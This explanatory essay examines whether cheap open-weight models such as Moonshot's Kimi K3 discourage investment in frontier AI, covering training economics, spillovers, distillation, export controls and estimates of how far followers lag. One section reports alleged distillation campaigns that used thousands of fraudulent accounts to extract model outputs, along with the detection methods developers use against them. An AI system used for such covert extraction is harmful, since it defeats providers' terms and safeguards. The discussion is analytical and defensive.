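# Do cheap competing AI models slow AI progress by discouraging investment?

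## The claim and what it depends on

A few companies spend very large sums to build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Other companies reach a similar level some months later and usually charge less. Some people in the field think these cheap competitors slow progress at the frontier by discouraging the investment behind it. Economists disagree about how imitation affects an industry, since it can take away the reward for inventing something but can also force firms to keep inventing to stay ahead.

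The dispute sharpened after the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 is a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Moonshot conceded in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model "still trails" two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but placed it ahead of every other model the company had tested. Developers preferred K3 to both in blind comparisons of code for web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot also promised to let anyone download the model by 27 July, and did so, according to Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026). American technology shares were already falling, and K3 added to the selling. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 1.4% on 17 July, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest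 Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

That same Friday Dean Ball of OpenAI posted six observations about K3 on X, which the user onusoz (2026) copied in full. Ball thought K3 was a very good model, roughly level with the best public models of early 2026 at coding, but doubted that it was cheap to run. The argument started with the third observation, that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are "inherently decelerationist" because they eventually "deter further AI capex". Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mainly data centres and chips. Ball aimed the remark at "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and who tend to welcome open-weight releases. In the fourth observation, Ball wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end up with the state providing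 AI as public infrastructure, which Ball called "full AI communism".

The post contains almost no argument for the claim about capex, but an essay Ball wrote in June comes closer. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted on 26 June, Ball described the few months after a model's release as a narrow window in which a laboratory has to cover its costs. After that, the model falls behind the frontier, "competition emerges, and margins compress".

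Ball has an obvious interest in the matter. Ball, who had earlier co-written the White House's AI Action Plan, published the post eleven days into a job at OpenAI, which began on 6 July according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models private and charges for access. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* pointed out that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that depends on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. Ball wrote the June essay before the job began, which is some evidence that Ball did not adopt the view for OpenAI's sake. It is not strong evidence, because FAI, the think tank where Ball had worked, had announced the job on 18 June. Companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model and Microsoft rents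 out computing power, so both gain when good models are free to download. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the discussion shallow.

Much of the early dispute was about the word "decelerationist". Ball was talking about the rate at which the best capability improves. Open-weight models plainly speed up diffusion, the spread of existing capability to users, but that is a separate question. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in Ball's defence in *On Kimi K3* and remarked that many readers had missed it. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), a trade-press account, reports that Ball drew the same distinction when challenged and allowed that open models help adoption about as much as closed ones do. A person can therefore believe both that K3 gave many more people access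 to strong AI and that it made the next major advance at the frontier less likely to find funding.

The loudest attacks were on Ball's fifth observation, which predicted that the Trump administration would scare regulated companies away from Chinese models by creating vague legal risk around them. White House technology adviser David Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael called him AI's "supreme village idiot" (Axios, *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026). Ball answered that he was making a forecast, not a recommendation. A week later, 235 companies signed a Microsoft-led letter defending open weights, which warned that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models "weakens competition" (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*.

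### How a model is made and sold

Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, using an algorithm that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well. The developer pays for this computation, called the training run, once, before selling anything. Each answer then adds to the cost because it requires chips and electricity. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and quote prices per million tokens.

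The accounts of a single model then come down to one line:

profit = (p − c) × q − F

Here F is the cost of the training run, p the price per million tokens, c the cost of serving a million tokens, and q the number of tokens sold, in millions, before customers move to something newer. The gross margin, (p − c) / p, is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. F is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so a developer that sells at the cost of serving (p = c) loses all of F however popular the model becomes.

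When a cheap rival arrives matters as much as its price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training run costs $3 billion and that the model earns $500 million a month above its serving costs while nothing comparable is on sale. The developer recovers the cost of the run in six months. If a rival arrives after four months and cuts those earnings to $100 million a month, recovery takes fourteen months in total. If a newer model then displaces this one a year after its release, the developer never recovers the full cost.

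A company can offer a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell answers, either by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive results. The company then sets the price, sees how customers use the model and can cut them off. Or it can publish the weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. A hosting company that paid no part of F can then start selling answers the same day, and it needs to charge only slightly more than c. A developer that still has to recover F cannot do so at that price, so open weights worry people who finance training.

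Publishing the weights does not make a model free to use, though. According to Latent Space's summary of notes by someone preparing to host K3, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than twice what a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips can hold in memory. A developer can also keep some control over what others charge. Moonshot's licence requires hosting companies with over $20 million a year in revenue to sign a separate agreement. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did. One day is too short for competition among hosts to take full effect, but the example shows that publishing the weights does not immediately bring the price down to the cost of serving the model.

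Moonshot had practical reasons to give the weights away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days of the launch, forcing it to stop taking new subscribers. Outside hosts have chips that Moonshot lacks, so they can serve customers it could not, while Moonshot still sells its own subscriptions and API access. Ball also suggested that Moonshot gave the weights away because very few people would pay for a Chinese model that was behind the frontier.

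### Cheap, open-weight and Chinese are different things

K3 was all three, at least compared with its American rivals, and much of the commentary treats the three as one property. The list prices of July 2026 show that they can occur separately. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the newsletter post *Model Drop* and the others from Fortune (2026).

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Dollars per million output tokens |
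|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | closed | 50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | closed | 30.00 |
| Kimi K3 | China | open | 15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | open | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | open | 0.87 |

K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol and about seventeen times as much as DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model. But The Decoder put K3's cost per task at about $0.94, close to Sol's, which implies that K3 used many more tokens to do the same work. Ball had also noticed K3's high token use.

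A model's country of origin also doesn't determine whether it is open. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, noted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had until that month sold its biggest models only through its own cloud service. In the United States, the start-up Thinking Machines released an open-weight model the day before K3 appeared, and OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some less capable models.

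The argument about investment depends on a competing model having a low price and a capability close to the leader's. A closed model from an American rival would reduce a leader's margin just as much if it were as good and as cheap. Open weights make the pressure stronger and harder to reverse, because the developer cannot later withdraw the model or raise the price that every host charges. Nationality matters only when a government covers a company's losses or forbids its own firms to buy. Ball wrote about open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any cheap follower, meaning any developer that reaches a given level of capability after the leader, usually at lower cost.

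### Five links

The claim that cheap models slow progress is a chain of cause and effect:

1. Capability spreads to followers. Companies that did not pay for the leader's research come to match its results, whether by reading its papers, by working out the same methods or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
2. Leads become short. The follower arrives before the leader has had time to earn back the training run.
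3. Prices and sales fall. Customers switch to the follower, or stay and pay less.
4. Training runs become less worth funding. The leader has smaller profits to reinvest, and outside investors expect too little from the next model to pay for it.
5. The frontier advances more slowly. The missing money would have bought progress, and nobody else supplies it.

The claim is true only if all five links hold. If followers match a leader on published tests but not on the work that customers pay most for, prices can hold up, and the middle link fails. If investors are paying for something other than the next model's profits, the link after that fails. If each link has a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a one-in-three chance. Even if every link holds, a steep fall in prices might cause only a small fall in investment, which might delay progress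 by a barely noticeable amount.

If the chain holds, AI progress will be slower than it would have been without cheap rivals, but it need not stop, and spending need not fall. If investment in frontier models doubles in a year in which it would otherwise have tripled, Ball is right even though investment rose. Likewise, a year of falling investment would not vindicate Ball if expensive credit or a shortage of electricity had caused the fall. In public debate, people often overlook this and treat the latest funding round or drop in share prices as the answer.

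Lambert accepts the claim. He wrote of Ball, "He is right", and welcomed the slower progress at the frontier that would follow. Mowshowitz accepts it in part. He argues that open models lower the financial reward for innovation but also let everyone build on them, and that the first effect would probably outweigh the second if the law forced every frontier developer to publish its weights. Tamay Besiroglu (2026) had argued in June that rivals threaten the laboratories' margins because staying ahead typically costs more than their existing models earn.

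Critics dispute different steps in the argument. The newsletter essay *Moonshot's Red Queen* disputes the effect on prices and sales. It predicts that K3 will not be a substitute for the best American models on many of the most valuable tasks, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products built around their models. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that turning models into a commodity need not deter investment. The essay *Open-source communism* makes a similar case, noting that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid to develop programming languages that anyone could use. The investor Tunguz expects competition to speed up innovation. Chizhik reports that Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects to how progress is measured, and would count how quickly people put AI to use as well as how quickly the best model improves.

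## How capability passes from leaders to followers

A follower usually has far less computing power, or compute, than the leader. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Yet in Interconnects in July 2026, Nathan Lambert ranked developers by their best model and placed Moonshot third and Zhipu fifth, above Meta and Google DeepMind. Either these companies get much more out of each chip, or they get part of the work for free. Economists call the free part a spillover, a benefit from one firm's research that reaches others who did not pay for it.

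The essay, published on 7 April, considers three ways to make up for a shortage of compute. A company can invent better methods faster than the leader does, reproduce the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Only invention can put it ahead of the leader. The other two can help it catch up, which is enough for Ball's argument because that depends only on a rival being close behind. Each matters only as far as it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If a new algorithm halves the cost of training for everybody, a company with ten times as much compute as its rival keeps that tenfold advantage.

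The author doubts that companies with little compute invent faster. Scarcity pushes them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has developed well-known ways to save memory and make reinforcement learning cheaper. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some of the best ideas help more at larger scale. OpenAI and Google, which have much more compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. K3 is some evidence on the other side, because Moonshot reported that changes to its design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, Kimi K2. But leaders rarely publish an equivalent figure, so it is hard to tell whether Moonshot improved faster than they did.

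### Papers, staff and the knowledge that something works

Published research is the cheapest channel, since anyone can read it. Lambert traced one of K3's components, a way of handling long texts called Kimi Delta Attention, back through an earlier Moonshot paper to academic work. Researchers introduced a similar method, Gated Delta Networks, in late 2024, and by mid-2026 models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia used versions of the idea. A paper gives a follower the method and some evidence that it works, usually at small scale. The follower still has to test whether it works in a model hundreds of times larger, and then pay for the training run.

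Leaders publish less than they used to, so much of what a follower wants to know exists only in people's heads. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described "algorithmic secrets" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She said they often come to a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry them from one employer to the next. Hiring such a researcher can save a follower months of failed experiments for the price of a salary. The new employer also needs the data, software and chips to use these secrets.

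Staff moves don't clearly favour followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but they also move the other way, and leaders pay more. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some secrets are stolen instead. Toner told the senators about a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023, and about Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips.

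A follower can also learn a great deal just from seeing that something is possible. Before a breakthrough, a company must decide whether to fund an approach that may fail. Once a rival has shown that the approach works, the risk is much smaller, even if the rival explains nothing. An Epoch AI article compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after one had done it.

A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, also spread quickly. OpenAI announced o1 as the first in September 2024, and several laboratories had their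 own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many but calls that figure speculative, so the ratio is only a rough indication.

Even with these spillovers, followers need a lot of time and compute. A company that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would still need, say, three months for its own training run, while the leader kept working. Companies also don't understand new models completely. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and most of that compute would be unnecessary if spillovers taught them everything they needed. The finding doesn't show how much compute spillovers save, since nobody knows how much more the two companies would have used without them, and some of the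 experiments may be original research. But it does show that followers aren't just copying other companies' methods. The author adds that leaders would have less reason to do research at all if followers could skip the experiments altogether, a concern the economist Kenneth Arrow raised long ago.

### Distillation

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. With a language model the work goes roughly like this:

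1. The developer collects a large set of prompts, chosen for the skills that the student should gain, such as fixing software or solving mathematics problems.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and records the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the developer records that too, because a worked solution teaches more than a bare result.
3. It throws out bad answers. Software can check many answers in mathematics and programming automatically.
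4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time. The student is not a blank model, since it has already learned language and general knowledge from an ordinary training run.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and the training algorithm rewards success.

In the fourth step, the algorithm penalises the student at each token by −log s(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote and s(w) is the probability the student gave it. The penalty is zero if s(w) is 1, and it grows as s(w) shrinks. Google researchers who developed the technique in 2015, for image and speech recognition, trained the student on the probability p(w) that the teacher gave to every possible output. Their penalty was −Σ p(w) log s(w), summed over all outputs. A company that buys answers from a rival normally gets only the text, so its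 student learns less from each answer.

Distillation does not give the follower the teacher model's weights. Toner stressed that nobody can steal a whole model this way, and that distillation only lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work. The follower still pays for the initial training run, the reinforcement learning and the teacher's answers.

Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. American companies have also learned from Chinese models. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data. The dispute is about developers who violate a competitor's terms of service by using its model to build a rival product.

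The clearest public data on how much a student model can learn through distillation comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Epoch AI compares the results on three tests: AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

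| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student needs much less storage. That student came within ten points of R1 on every test. The smallest student still solved 84% of the MATH problems but scored about 50 points below R1 on AIME. On GPQA, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A buyer who looked only at MATH would think the smallest student had kept most of R1's ability.

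The same problem makes it hard to say how much compute distillation saves. The students needed at least hundreds of times less initial training compute than comparable models without a teacher on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. To estimate savings across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI's author uses two weaker comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so the author treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The author concludes, with low confidence, that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further.

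A saving of that size would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. If distillation made a follower's compute four times as effective, the leader would still have two and a half times as much effective compute. The author gives other reasons to doubt that followers will catch up. Developers can tune a distilled model to do well on particular tests even though it does worse on tasks that need broad knowledge. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which followers have to set up and run themselves. And leaders can withhold their best models. The author expected the gap in capability not to narrow much over the next two or three years, but admitted that the evidence was thin.

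K3 appeared three months later and, by Lambert's estimate, reduced the gap. It showed that followers' tenfold shortage of compute protects leaders less than the essay's conclusion might suggest. This is still consistent with the essay, since K3 trailed two American models and the essay included the caveat that companies short of compute could stay close behind.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

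Public evidence of unauthorised distillation comes mostly from the companies that allege it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, saying that they focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use, and that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

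These are large numbers for distillation. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Lambert suggests that an exchange with Claude might use 10,000 tokens, in which case Moonshot's exchanges would total about 34 billion tokens. Exchanges differ in length and usefulness, but Moonshot plausibly had enough material to improve a model.

Anthropic's newer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also alleges that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the American government to act against them, so it has a reason to present the problem as serious. But OpenAI and Google have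 reported similar campaigns, and Toner, who has no competing product, told the Senate that the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies was strong.

The American government made a narrower charge about K3. Reuters (2026) reported that on 22 July, six days after the launch, White House technology official Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distillation and had used Nvidia servers in Thailand that fall under American export controls. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to Fortune (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected them and said that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. *AI experts blast US claims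 of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers objected that Washington had shown no evidence.

Moonshot's best-known reply was a joke by Randy Xia, a member of its team. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Xia's comment that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, which deserved a Guinness world record. Xia's dates are selective, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but five weeks is still too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch. However, distillation comes late in the process, and a developer could add a teacher model's answers to a model it had already been training for months. The timing therefore rules out K3 being a copy of Fable, but not Moonshot having used Fable to improve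 it.

Anthropic's September figures do little to support the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed with high confidence targeted its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. The only attempt on Fable that it described was by Zhipu, which sought hacking skills and gave up. The public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs is stronger than the evidence that it trained K3 on Fable's.

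Before the White House made its charge, Lambert wrote that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Lambert thought Moonshot was solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, and solving them well. Catching up also costs less than inventing the next approach, whether or not a company uses distillation. Ball agreed that distillation did not explain K3, even though Ball's new employer had accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. But neither had inside knowledge of Moonshot's training data, and Lambert was relying partly on an impression from a visit to the company.

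Toner had taken a similar position in testimony in April, calling distillation "far from the only factor" behind the speed of Chinese followers and rating several others as at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese researchers. American security agencies disagree. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies added that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out the cost of distilled data. CyberScoop reports that they inferred the importance of distillation from the scale of the campaigns.

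That is a weak inference, because the number of exchanges measures how much a company tried to take and is a poor guide to how much better its model became. K3's uneven abilities are also ambiguous evidence. The Decoder reported that an independent British test found K3 far behind frontier models at cybersecurity tasks, that it also lagged in mathematics, and that both gaps could point to distillation. Anthropic's list of what Moonshot targeted in Claude included neither subject, which would fit that explanation. But a company with few chips might neglect the same subjects for lack of compute. The direct test would be to retrain K3 without the disputed data, which only Moonshot could do. For now, Epoch AI's several-fold estimate is the best available guide to how much distillation can do, but how much it contributed to K3 is unknown.

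### What leaders can do, and what it costs them

If followers caught up mostly through distillation, leaders could lengthen their leads by guarding their models better. Such measures can achieve less the more followers rely on papers, staff and their own research.

*Detecting extraction.* Stout argues that the company selling access is better placed than any regulator to notice copying, because it can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. Anthropic says it looks for irregular activity, traces groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, blocks suspicious requests and can require users to prove who they are. It also shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

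These defences can also harm honest customers. Toner warned that many of them will flag legitimate activity and make the product harder to use. The American agencies suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected would then pay for worse answers and have no way of knowing. A company that promises banks and hospitals a reliable product would be taking a considerable risk. It is also unclear how well the defences work. Anthropic attributed about seven times as many exchanges to Moonshot in its September figures as in its February figures, although the two may cover periods of different lengths, and better detection would also raise the count.

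Stout also concludes that if the government restricts open-weight models to protect companies with poor security, those companies have less reason to improve it.

A leader can restrict access by refusing customers in certain countries, as Anthropic does with China, or by selling its best model only to customers it has approved. The second approach seems to work against distillation. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of hacking risks, not to prevent copying. With fewer customers to cover the cost of training, the leader has to charge the remaining ones more or accept a lower profit. Refused customers may also turn to a follower, giving it revenue it would not otherwise have had.

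*Delaying release.* A delay holds back only rivals that need access to the model. The invented model from the previous section earns $500 million a month for four months, until a rival arrives. If the rival depends on copying the model's outputs, it can't start until the release, so a two-month delay holds both companies back equally. The leader gets the same four months of high earnings, only later. If the rival is working from papers and its own experiments, it arrives on the same date regardless, so the leader gets two months of high earnings instead of four and loses $1 billion.

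*Keeping models internal.* A laboratory may still want to hold back a model it can use itself. Epoch AI's author expects this to become important, because leaders can run more copies of stronger models to speed up their own research. In April the author judged the gains to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Keeping a model internal also prevents outsiders from distilling it. But an internal model earns nothing directly, so the laboratory has to recover the training cost from later models or from investors. It could compromise by selling a smaller model distilled from the internal one. This would give customers some of the benefit and followers a weaker model to copy, but the laboratory could lose customers to a competitor willing to sell a better one.

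*Seeking sanctions.* Leaders can also ask the government for help. After the charge against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible, as was adding the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before exporting certain goods to a listed firm. The White House avoided attacking open models in general. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

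Such help depends on politics that a laboratory doesn't control. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to an export blacklist by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would also do little about a model that is already public. Stout notes that it restricts exports to the listed company but doesn't stop an American from downloading the weights. A ban on the weights could fail in court, because the main sanctions law exempts informational materials.

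The US government has since acted mostly on chips. In November the Commerce Department increased its scrutiny of AI chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). On 24 November it blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six other firms for the suspected diversion of chips to China rather than for distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

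Chip restrictions could slow followers considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take twelve or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. No such cut-off has happened, but the forecast fits Epoch AI's view that compute matters more than copying.

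The restrictions also have drawbacks for the United States. Chipmakers lose sales. Stout cites a study of export controls from 2007, which found that they reduced Chinese imports at first but led the affected firms to spend more on their own research. Ball has called China's open-weight strategy partly an unintended result of American export controls, and Moonshot's shortage of chips for serving K3 fits that account.

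## How long a lead lasts

In the invented example of a $3 billion training run, the leader needed six months without a comparable rival to recover its costs quickly. Published estimates of how far followers lag behind the leader range from about five weeks to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

### Measuring a gap in months

Most estimates look backward. An analyst takes a follower's new model, notes its score on some set of tests, and finds the date when a leader first offered a model that good. The difficulty is that leaders release models only every few weeks or months, so there is rarely one with exactly the same score. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways around this:

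- Match the follower to the next leading model above it. By the time that model came out, the frontier had already passed the follower's level, so the gap looks too short.
- Match it to the next model below. The frontier had not yet reached the follower's level, so the gap looks too long.
- Fit a line through each side's scores over time and measure how many months apart the lines are. This uses all the data, but the answer depends on the type of line, and one unusually good model barely changes it.

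On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many tests, K3's preliminary score fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. K3 launched on 16 July 2026, 5.3 months after the weaker GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and 4.4 months after the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). The trend lines gave a longer gap of 6.1 months, probably because K3 was better than the Chinese trend predicted.

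The choice of tests matters even more. The table gives K3's lag in months on three indexes. The middle row is from Sebastian Raschka, who counted from the release of the weights on 27 July, and the other rows are from scaling01.

| Index | Next model above | Next model below | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | – | – |
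| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The testing company Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand, and 58% of the weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit K3. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's capability, the capability at which a model should score 50% on each test, and how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

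scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index as a measure of general ability, but grants that the Intelligence Index matches users' experience well because it concentrates on economically useful tasks. Customers pay for useful work, so the shorter estimates may say more about lost sales.

An investor deciding whether to fund a new model needs to forecast how long followers will take to match it. In July, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, around 23 December. That is 8.6 months after the launch, much longer than the backward gap of about five months. Moonshot seems to have been quicker. Its October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 had rated Fable 5 about equal to Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six and a half months after Mythos Preview, earlier than scaling01's entire 90% range. However,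 the forecast used Epoch AI's index, which doesn't always agree with the Progress Index.

### The gap in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. This "next model above" method tends to give short gaps. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Moonshot's K3 was 95 days behind. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Moonshot had already launched K3.1 Pro with an API on 23 October, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), so customers could buy access to it 52 days after Fable 5.1's release.

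By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A backward gap grows by one day every day until a better follower appears, whatever the leaders do, so the increase does not mean that they had sped up. The November releases did increase their lead in score. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, raised the best score on the Progress Index to 368, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

That step was eight points on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Fable 5.1 scored 166, and the newsletter's 11 November issue reported 174 for Fable 5.2. Epoch AI had found that open-weight models were an average of eight points behind between January and May. So a follower that had exactly caught up with Fable 5.1 on this index would have been a typical distance behind again within ten weeks.

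Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months over that period. It considered an open-weight model to have caught up when the model beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test results. When it required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the gap rose to six months. Epoch AI also averaged over every day of the period, including the long waits between open releases, whereas Raschka's figures cover only release days. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

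Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in July that K3 had cut the gap between open and closed models, and between Chinese and American ones, to perhaps three to five months, from a "debated 6-9 months". This was his judgement rather than a calculation. On Epoch AI's looser definition, the average gap had been well below six months all along, so part of the apparent drop may come from measuring the gap differently. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, which supports Lambert's new range.

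Leads are longer in some areas. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If so, a business that tries a cheap model on its own work may find it further behind than the published scores imply.

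It is not clear that leads are shrinking. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds that open models' lag behind closed ones on an Artificial Analysis index fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But in the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. Extrapolations also disagree. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, which would close the gap in about eleven months. But scaling01's trend lines on Epoch AI's index never meet.

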